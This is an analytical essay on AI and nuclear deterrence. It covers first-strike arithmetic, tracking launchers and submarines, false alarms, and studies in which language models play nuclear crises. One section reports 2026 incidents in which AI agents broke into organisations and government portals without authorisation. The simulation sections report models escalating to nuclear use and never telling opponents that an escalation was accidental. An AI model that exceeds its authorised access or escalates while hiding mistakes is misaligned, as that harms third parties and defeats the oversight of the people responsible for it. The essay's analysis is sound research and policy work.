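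The danger may have been growing before today's AI arrived. States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them and building many of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* ("counterforce" means attacking weapons rather than cities), Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is undermining the first two methods. According to their summary in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. Better guidance has since raised the figure to about 90 per cent. At that rate, three warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would have about an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all, if each warhead succeeded or failed independently and the victim did not launch its missiles before the warheads arrived.

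That improvement came mainly from better navigation. AI would matter most for finding mobile launchers and submarines, because they are the weapons most likely to survive an attack on the silos.

### Why destroying nearly everything is not enough

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that the attack destroys all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the chance for each launcher is 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is still about 37 per cent.

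| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 82% |

A missile shield would considerably improve the attacker's odds, because even a shield that could never stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. If each surviving launcher fired one missile and the shield stopped nine in ten, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would have a 61 per cent chance of escaping retaliation altogether.

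The table assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. In a strike planned with AI, their fates would be linked, because the same satellites, training data and software would locate all the targets. Shared failures make a perfect strike more likely, but they also make a failed one much worse for the attacker. Suppose the targeting system has a 5 per cent chance of failing completely and otherwise finds every launcher. Each launcher still has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 to 95 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, all 100 survive.

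An attacker would struggle to estimate the chance of such a failure. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nobody can rehearse a strike on every enemy submarine at once. His co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubts that a president would accept an AI system's claim to have found all of China's weapons. Horowitz (2026) warns that overconfidence could be very damaging if an algorithm for a nuclear task was trained on too little data or can be hacked.

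A defender's weapons can also fail together. If all 100 launchers depend on one communications network, a single cyberattack could disable them all at once. This is a good reason to keep several kinds of weapon with different weaknesses, as the United States does with its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

### How large a prize would justify the gamble?

The political scientist Robert Powell studied nuclear brinkmanship with game theory. David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses that work to derive the smallest prize for which a state would strike first:

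V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the loss from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. A state that waits gets 0, because peace continues. With the figures from the AGI example (an 80 per cent chance of success, a cost of 1 and a loss of 40), a strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 11.25, or 21.25 if the loss doubles. A larger loss deters a strike because a state can avoid that loss by waiting, which it could not do in Tan's race to AGI.

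With a loss of 40 and 100 launchers to destroy, the threshold is about 6,900 if the attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, 72 at 99 per cent and about 5 at 99.9 per cent. Better sensors would make little practical difference to an attacker with poor odds, but a small improvement when that chance is already close to 100 per cent could make an absurd gamble look reasonable.

The formula also assumes that waiting is safe. A simple extension, which is not in Tan's paper, drops that assumption. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival will strike first and inflict the same loss of 40. Waiting then carries an expected loss of 4, and the threshold in the first example falls from 11.25 to 6.25. If the state puts the chance at 20 per cent, the loss cancels out, as it does in the AGI race, and the threshold falls to 1.25. Above 20 per cent, a more destructive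 war makes striking first more attractive. A state is therefore less likely to be attacked if its rival does not fear a first strike.

### Finding launchers that move

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. An attacker has to find each truck, track it and hit it before it moves too far. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness, and intercepted signals may reveal a truck's location, but these sources produce more data than human analysts can read.

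AI is well suited to that job. Winter-Levy suggests that a state could train software on pictures of the launchers (China has paraded many of them through Beijing) and on what it knows about their weight and speed. Even a rough location would help, because in most unclassified models the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

That area grows quickly after the last sighting. On open ground, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, and within about 1,250 after half an hour. Faster analysis and missiles based closer to the target therefore greatly help the attacker. But doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area, and the defender can build better engines without advanced AI.

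Iraq's mobile missiles were extremely hard to find in the 1991 Gulf War, and the United States now has much better sensors. Lieber and Press take this as a sign that hiding is getting harder. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) replies that existing research implicitly assumes the owners will operate their launchers badly, and so vastly underestimates how hard the missiles are to track. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, finds that many countermeasures to space-based radar are cheap or already available, and concludes that such radar is unlikely to meaningfully threaten the survival of mobile missiles.

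Some of these countermeasures are simple, such as building decoys or covering stretches of road with netting. A defender could also change how real launchers look, so that software trained on parade photographs misses them. If 100 launchers move among 400 convincing decoys, an attacker must tell them apart or attack 500 targets. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, though this would be a dangerous escalation.

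Mobile launchers are most vulnerable before they disperse, because an attacker then has fewer and easier targets to hit. A government can disperse them when it raises its alert level. A nervous government would want to do this early in a crisis, and its rival might mistake the move for preparation to attack.

### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find, and a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) lists the steps in hunting one: keeping sensors where the submarine is likely to be, sharing the data quickly, directing the search and then confirming that the contact is a missile submarine. Seawater blocks radar, so most searches rely on sound. AI could combine faint noises with small magnetic disturbances and traces of a surface wake, and underwater drones could investigate the result.

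Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that better software can't solve the whole problem, because a search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine or noise. Software that makes a million checks an hour and is wrong only once in 100,000 would still report ten submarines an hour that don't exist. Operators can make it stricter, but then it will miss more faint signals from real submarines.

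The submarine can also slip into water that the searcher has already covered. By the standard formula for random search, sweeping an area equal to the whole patrol zone finds a moving submarine 63 per cent of the time. Sweeping three times that area raises the figure to 95 per cent. With ten submarines at sea, even the longer search would have a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one, and the searcher would still have to track the ones it had found until it attacked.

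Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because the same technology helps to protect them. Russia and China keep theirs in defended waters near home, known as bastions, where sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain than off a distant coast. American submarines are quieter and can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean.

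China is nevertheless trying to make some waters more transparent. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a congressional commission, describes a planned network of seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites. An AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain" would combine their data. The network is still in development, and Horowitz thinks full transparency is unlikely because underwater communication is so difficult. He worries more about confined waters such as the Taiwan Strait. A network there would mainly threaten American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, rather than missile submarines far out in the Pacific.

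The most recent study of these technologies also suggests that submarines will stay hard to find. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, could improve detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a serious threat to submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is reducing the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it examines, so submarines may be getting harder to detect there.

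Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, however, warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that the difficulty of hiding submarines from future sensors may prove "insuperable". Gottemoeller (2021), the chief American negotiator of the New START arms treaty, argues that sensors everywhere and large-scale data analysis are already making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Sanchez and Stefanick have the better technical case for now, because they examine how particular sensors would perform. But Lieber and Press note that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War, so a government can evidently have less protection at sea than it thinks.

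### Command networks and missile defence

An attacker might not need to destroy every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites that look for launches, radars, command posts and communications links. AI could find flaws in their software or help to track the mobile command posts. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible but least certain route. He thinks it might delay a response long enough to help with the rest of the strike.

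Such an attack would be hard to rely on. Nuclear powers use several networks with different software, and some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. An attacker might need to stay inside a network for a long time, which would risk discovery and might look like the start of a war. The attacker would also have to practise on a model of the network, and secrecy would limit the model's accuracy.

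Cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed Britain. The letter may order a nuclear response. The Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system so that it, too, could retaliate if its leaders were cut off.

Missile defence is even harder. A shield protecting the United States would have to stop hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within 30 minutes. AI could help predict their paths and distinguish warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn what the decoys look like mainly from the rival's missile tests, which the rival could stage to mislead it. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would bypass a missile shield.

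In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost is the main obstacle to a first strike, and that AI could remove it by making military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then afford radar and laser satellites over every ocean, drones to follow the submarines they found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can always build more missiles than the defender can afford to stop. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

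But that example requires a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies don't establish even a tenfold reduction. Research and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. He expects manufacturing and components to become cheaper too, but those savings are harder to predict.

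It is also uncertain whether his satellites could track submarines. He accepts that the lasers need clear weather, and Stefanick found no evidence that radar can reliably track deep, slow submarines in the open ocean. The argument is stronger if AI advances too fast for the rival to respond. Lalwani agrees that such a leap could change the balance, and Winter-Levy accepts that one side could have an advantage for shorter periods. If progress is ordinary, the evidence favours those who expect countries to remain able to retaliate after a first strike, especially the United States and Russia. China has fewer weapons, so it could lose fewer of them and still retaliate.

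### Fear of vulnerability does its own damage

Some analysts quoted in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* think even a vulnerable arsenal may deter an attack, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is still frightening. The Cold War gives them some support, since the United States did not attack when Soviet submarines were easy to follow. But the country that owns the arsenal may be less confident of this, and the steps it takes to protect itself can make war more likely.

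One option is launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. This saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. It also leaves leaders only minutes to decide, so a false alarm could start the war the policy was meant to prevent. Pimpale expects fear of AI to push states towards launch on warning well before anyone could carry out a successful first strike.

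A government could also delegate authority to launch, so that commanders or an automatic system could retaliate if its leaders were killed. A rival would then gain less by killing the leaders, but more people or machines would be able to fire by mistake. The third option is to build more launchers. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, doubling the number from 100 to 200 reduces its chance of destroying them all from 37 to 13 per cent. But the extra missiles can also threaten the rival's silos, which gives the rival reason to respond.

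Arms control used to limit some of this competition, but it is now very weak. New START, which capped American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May the five-yearly review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document, even after its chair cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

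Meanwhile, the build-ups continue. President Trump announced the Golden Dome missile shield in January 2025 and still wants it, although Congress has resisted the cost. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July 2026, only its third such test. In 2023, the Pentagon expected China to have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035, according to *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023). France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal too.

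AI is probably not the main cause of these decisions. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend New START mainly to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's expansion, and it describes China's motives as uncertain. But better sensors and missile defenses against the few missiles that survive a first strike would give Beijing another reason to keep expanding its arsenal, even if neither worked as well as promised.

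Lieber and Press conclude that further nuclear cuts could be dangerous, because they leave fewer targets while the non-nuclear means of attacking them improve. The launcher calculation supports this conclusion, but only as an argument against treaties that limit nuclear weapons alone. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could also limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that a country with a clear lead in AI would agree, since only its rival would benefit. But the leader would also gain something if the treaty persuaded a frightened rival not to keep its missiles ready to launch within minutes.

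## Could AI systems escalate a crisis before leaders can stop it?

A false alarm can cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows in scale or violence without any leader deciding that it should. This danger existed during the Cold War, but AI could add new sources of error and leave people less time to catch them.

### From an error to a decision to retaliate

Suppose American and Chinese warships are facing each other near Taiwan, and AI guards the military networks on both sides. An American program mistakes a faulty update for an intrusion, blocks the apparent source and disrupts a Chinese military server. The Chinese system detects an attack and responds by disabling an American relay that also carries missile-warning data. American officers lose some of that data, as they might expect to just before a nuclear strike. They have minutes to advise the president, and the software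 that assembles their evidence rates an attack as highly likely.

Only the first step in this invented case is a malfunction. The Chinese system correctly detected an attack on it, and the American officers really had lost a relay, as they believed, so more accurate software on the Chinese side would not have stopped the escalation.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports similar warnings from two researchers in a long-running US-China dialogue. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes a scenario in which a defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and a rival mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before understanding what happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control.

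In financial markets, programs have already reacted to one another faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the main American share index down by about 9 per cent, before it recovered much of the loss the same afternoon. Prices in one important futures market began to recover after the exchange's own software halted trading for five seconds, but no authority has the power to impose a similar pause on two rival militaries.

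### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. Relations were very poor because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a malfunction, although he was not certain. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

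Petrov reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He judged the alarm against things the satellites could not measure, such as how a nuclear war would probably begin and how often new equipment fails, and he acted on that judgement when a more obedient officer might have passed the warning on.

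Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and the leaders above him might have doubted the alarm too, so popular accounts overstate his role when they sometimes make him the only obstacle to nuclear war. Engineers could build some of his reasoning into software, for instance by requiring confirmation from radar. But they would have to think of each rule in advance, whereas Petrov could deal with a situation nobody had planned for.

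How much leaders should trust an alarm also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real, and how that chance changes if better software makes false alarms ten times rarer.

| Chance of an attack that day | False alarm on 1 day in 1,000 | False alarm on 1 day in 10,000 |
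|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (an ordinary day) | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 (a severe crisis) | 91% | 99% |

Better software would help by reducing false alarms, but leaders would find the remaining ones harder to dismiss, especially in a crisis. The figures in the left-hand column are also only a government's beliefs. A government that has come to expect a first strike will trust an alarm it ought to doubt, so the fear that drives an arms race can make a technical fault more dangerous.

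### Would officers overrule the software?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. More reliable software can make it worse. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite earlier research in which people made this mistake more often with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Military software also changes how many people look at the evidence. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed only 20 people using the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. This is much more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice that something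 is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues tested automation bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which could be wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers told them whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

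The cadets changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the public. They changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, but this difference had almost no effect on the public. The cadets responded about the same to a machine as to a person. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education and familiarity with AI may help people trust software to the right degree.

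The result is encouraging but limited. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to change their minds. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. An officer who fears an incoming missile has much more at stake than a cadet filling in a survey for a little course credit.

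People can also wrongly reject a machine's correct output. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado after its software misclassified the jet as a missile, killing both airmen. Requiring a human to approve every shot would not have saved the airliner. It matters more whether people have the time and independent information to tell when the machine is wrong.

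### Who ordered the attack?

Even after a government correctly traces an attack to a rival's AI, it still has to work out whether the rival ordered the attack or lost control of the system, or whether someone else hijacked it. Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide, according to the Straits Times report.

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that a developer can take a long time to learn that its own AI agents carried out an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. For about a week, the company could have sincerely but wrongly denied responsibility.

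Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. AI companies' agents also reached an Australian government portal without authorisation, and the Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed American government sites.

None of these incidents became a military crisis. Australia is an American ally, and the companies had good reason to explain what had happened. If the portal had belonged to China's defence ministry, Beijing would have had much less reason to accept the explanation, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also call it an accident. A hotline would help only if the person who answered knew what had happened. After these incidents, a state could also attack deliberately and blame a runaway agent.

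### Language models in a nuclear crisis

If officers or leaders ask a language model for advice during such a crisis, its tendencies could matter too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a threat to a regime's survival and reports that the rival was about to strike first.

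On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. Each then chose an action without seeing the other's choice, and the action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions formed an escalation ladder. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Another 11 ran from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and the last ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to destroying the rival's cities.

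At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95 per cent of the games. The models made 268 nuclear moves, including threats, after which the opponent had at least one more turn, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. When a model actually used nuclear weapons, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time in Payne's main results and in 4 out of 28 cases in an appendix. De-escalation always meant less violence rather than a concession, because no model chose any of the eight concessions in any game.

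The games also included accidents. Whenever a model made a nuclear move, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with a move one to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and the simulation revealed each one only to the side that had it. No model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, though the instructions prompted models to consider doing so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

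Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, but the accident rule turned it into an attack on the rival's cities. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had just described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

The game's rules explain a good deal of these results. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. A model playing to win therefore had strong reasons to escalate. Human players might have done the same, but Payne had none to compare the models with.

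Deadlines made a large difference too. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. The deadline set the turn on which the game ended and did not give the model less time to work out a move. The result is therefore better evidence of how a player acts when it expects to lose for good and has one last chance to prevent it than of how it acts when it has less time to decide.

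### A calmer result from a different test

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found that models were much less likely to use nuclear weapons. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts, with real countries in the leading role. Each model chose among five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

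Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole gap. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no opponent or score. A real adviser would probably face conditions between those of the two studies, since crises go on for many rounds but leaders do not win them by scoring points.

Less reassuringly, the answers were often inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would see a confident recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a different one.

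The prompt's wording and the country being advised also mattered. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised one model's rate of nuclear threats and use by 8 percentage points, though most models changed little. Across all eight models, that rate was 31 per cent when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Payne's games were all in English, and language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

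Both 2026 studies follow work from 2024 on models now long out of date. Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented countries and found that most escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China conflict with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. This comparison with humans is still valuable because neither 2026 study has one.

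### How models choose in arms-race games

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories, each built around a simple game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. The story has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

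Each model made one choice for each side, as if it were playing a copy of itself. The table shows how often the two choices produced the best combined result. The third game, Chicken, resembles a crisis more than an arms race. Two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome is that neither does.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
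| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

A player that followed its own incentives would cooperate more in the assurance game, but GPT-5.2 and Claude cooperated less. They may have been responding to the story as much as to the incentives. When Cobben and colleagues stripped the prisoner's dilemmas down to the numbers, the models defected about 91 per cent of the time. A defence ministry that gave a model only a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice than one that described what was at stake in the crisis.

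Cobben and colleagues also tried to encourage cooperation in six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side worked best, raising the share of good outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points. Promises were less reliable, and in Chicken the collision rate rose from 6 to 26 per cent when players could exchange messages and to 38 per cent when they could make contracts. Models often drove straight on after reading that the other side would swerve. Reassurance could backfire in the same way in a real crisis if a government took it as a sign that its rival would give in.

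### From a model's play to a state's decision

These experiments can show that a model's advice is unstable, or that a particular prompt makes the model more aggressive. Those are good reasons not to rely on a single answer. The experiments can also reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to look for, such as the failure to tell an opponent about an accident. A military could run similar tests on any system before using it.

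Simulations can't show how often a state that uses AI for advice would go to war. Real leaders hear from generals, diplomats and allies, and they can ask for more information or wait. They also fear for their own lives and families. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, so it might behave quite differently from the commercial models in the simulations. There is also no real record to check the simulations against, because no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use.

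The largest gap is that none of these experiments gives experienced officers a model's recommendation in a simulated nuclear crisis and measures whether their decisions change. Payne and Jensen study what models recommend, while Kahn and colleagues study whether people follow advice about the shape of an aircraft. The claim that AI advisers would make leaders more aggressive therefore remains plausible but unproven.

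### Could AI slow a crisis down?

AI could also give leaders better information and more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten minutes to assess the warning. If software did that work in two minutes, the president would have eight more minutes to think. It could also compare satellite, radar and communications data at once, which might expose a false alarm from a single sensor.

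Claude showed useful caution in one of Payne's games about a first strike. Its prompt stated that an attack was imminent, but Claude noted that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it could cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. It first chose to return its forces to their starting positions, which is similar to what Petrov did. In the same scenario against a different opponent, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn. Claude later abandoned its caution, escalated and won.

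No documented crisis has yet escalated through the chain described above. This counts against claims that such a disaster is nearly certain whenever militaries adopt AI, but it is only weak evidence that the risk is small, because nuclear powers have had few serious confrontations since they began using these systems. Even if each crisis had a 25 per cent chance of escalating this way, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of ten crises did.

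Whether AI slows a crisis depends largely on how governments use the time it saves. They could spend the extra eight minutes checking the warning, or they could launch sooner. A government that fears its weapons will be destroyed before it can launch them will find it much harder to wait, however good its software is.

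## Would a state attack a rival's AI project to avoid falling behind?

A state that expects to become weaker than a rival may attack now, even when there is no crisis. This is called a preventive attack, whereas a preemptive attack answers a strike that the state believes is imminent. If the United States or China thought the other was about to build a superintelligence, it might consider attacking the laboratories and data centres involved.

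### Why a promise may not be enough

Because war is destructive, there is usually a settlement that both states prefer to fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that this holds under very broad conditions. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 0.2 from the damage either way, so fighting is worth 0.3 to each on average. Both should prefer any division that gives each more than 0.3.

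Now suppose that one state will soon have much better AI, which would cut the other's chance of winning a later war to 40 per cent. Fighting would then be worth only 0.2 to the declining state, so the rising state could offer it 0.2 and expect it to accept. The declining state does better by attacking now, which is worth 0.3 to it. A guarantee of at least 0.3 would prevent the war, and the rising state would be willing to give one, because it could keep up to 0.7 instead of the 0.3 it would get from fighting. But nothing would make the rising state keep its word once it had the AI, which is known as the commitment problem.

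Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the danger is greatest when the shift in power is both large and fast. To see why, suppose that in the example above the stakes are ten years of income and the AI arrives after one year. Even if the rising state handed over all of the first year's income, the declining state would get only 0.1 plus a fifth of the remaining 0.9, or 0.28 in total, so it would still attack. If the AI arrived after two years, the rising state could hand over both years' income, raising the total to 0.36, which would be enough to prevent the attack.

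AI could make promises even harder to believe. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a penalty that looks huge today might look trivial to a country once AI had made its economy many times larger. The leaders who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds once they had the power to dominate others.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Such claims are hard to test because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains, researchers need to measure what leaders expected, not just how power actually shifted. The wars Taylor described were also all fought before nuclear weapons existed.

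### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of attacks on AI projects could keep the peace. They expect that if a great power seeks dominance through AI, a rival will sabotage its project. If both sides know this, neither should seek dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already describes the position of the United States and China, even without a treaty.

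The commitment problem explains only one of a rival's reasons for sabotage, the fear of being dominated. A rival may also fear that the builders will lose control of their AI, and even a binding promise not to dominate others would not ease that fear.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes and wider hostilities. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. The table adds invented losses to their ladder. As before, the declining state gets 0.2 if its rival's project succeeds and keeps an even share of 0.5 if sabotage stops the project.

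| Step | Example | Cost to the attacker | Smallest chance of success that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often | 0.02 | 7% |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power | 0.1 | 33% |
| Missile strike | Destroying the data centre | 0.2 | 67% |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | 0.3 or more | Never worthwhile |

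On these figures, covert sabotage is worth trying even if it will probably fail, which makes it hard to discourage through better security. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, makes the same point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. If an attacker has almost nothing to lose, a low chance of success is little reason not to try.

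For Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to keep the peace, each state must be able to see what its rival is building and to disable it. Both must know what would provoke an attack, and a victim must be able to tell who was responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest measures including publicising the escalation ladder, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles.

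### Would a rival see the danger in time?

In a model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, which Monteiro summarises in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, preventive war happens only when a rival is unsure what a state is doing. If the rival can see the state's decisions perfectly, the state never starts a military programme that would shift the balance of power, because it knows the rival would attack.

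AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China could easily miss an important advance, or mistake normal work for a bid for dominance and sabotage it needlessly. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, doubts that outside signs alone could show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work.

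The fear of falling behind would grow if AI progress sped up. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. If an intelligence agency took six months to confirm the change, the rival would by then have made progress that used to take five years.

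*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that spying on AI companies is easy, because one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most of them. It also argues that the threat of attack would give each state leverage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day check a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. The point about spying is convincing for today's companies but less so for a secret government project. The AI inspectors don't exist yet, and both governments would have to trust them.

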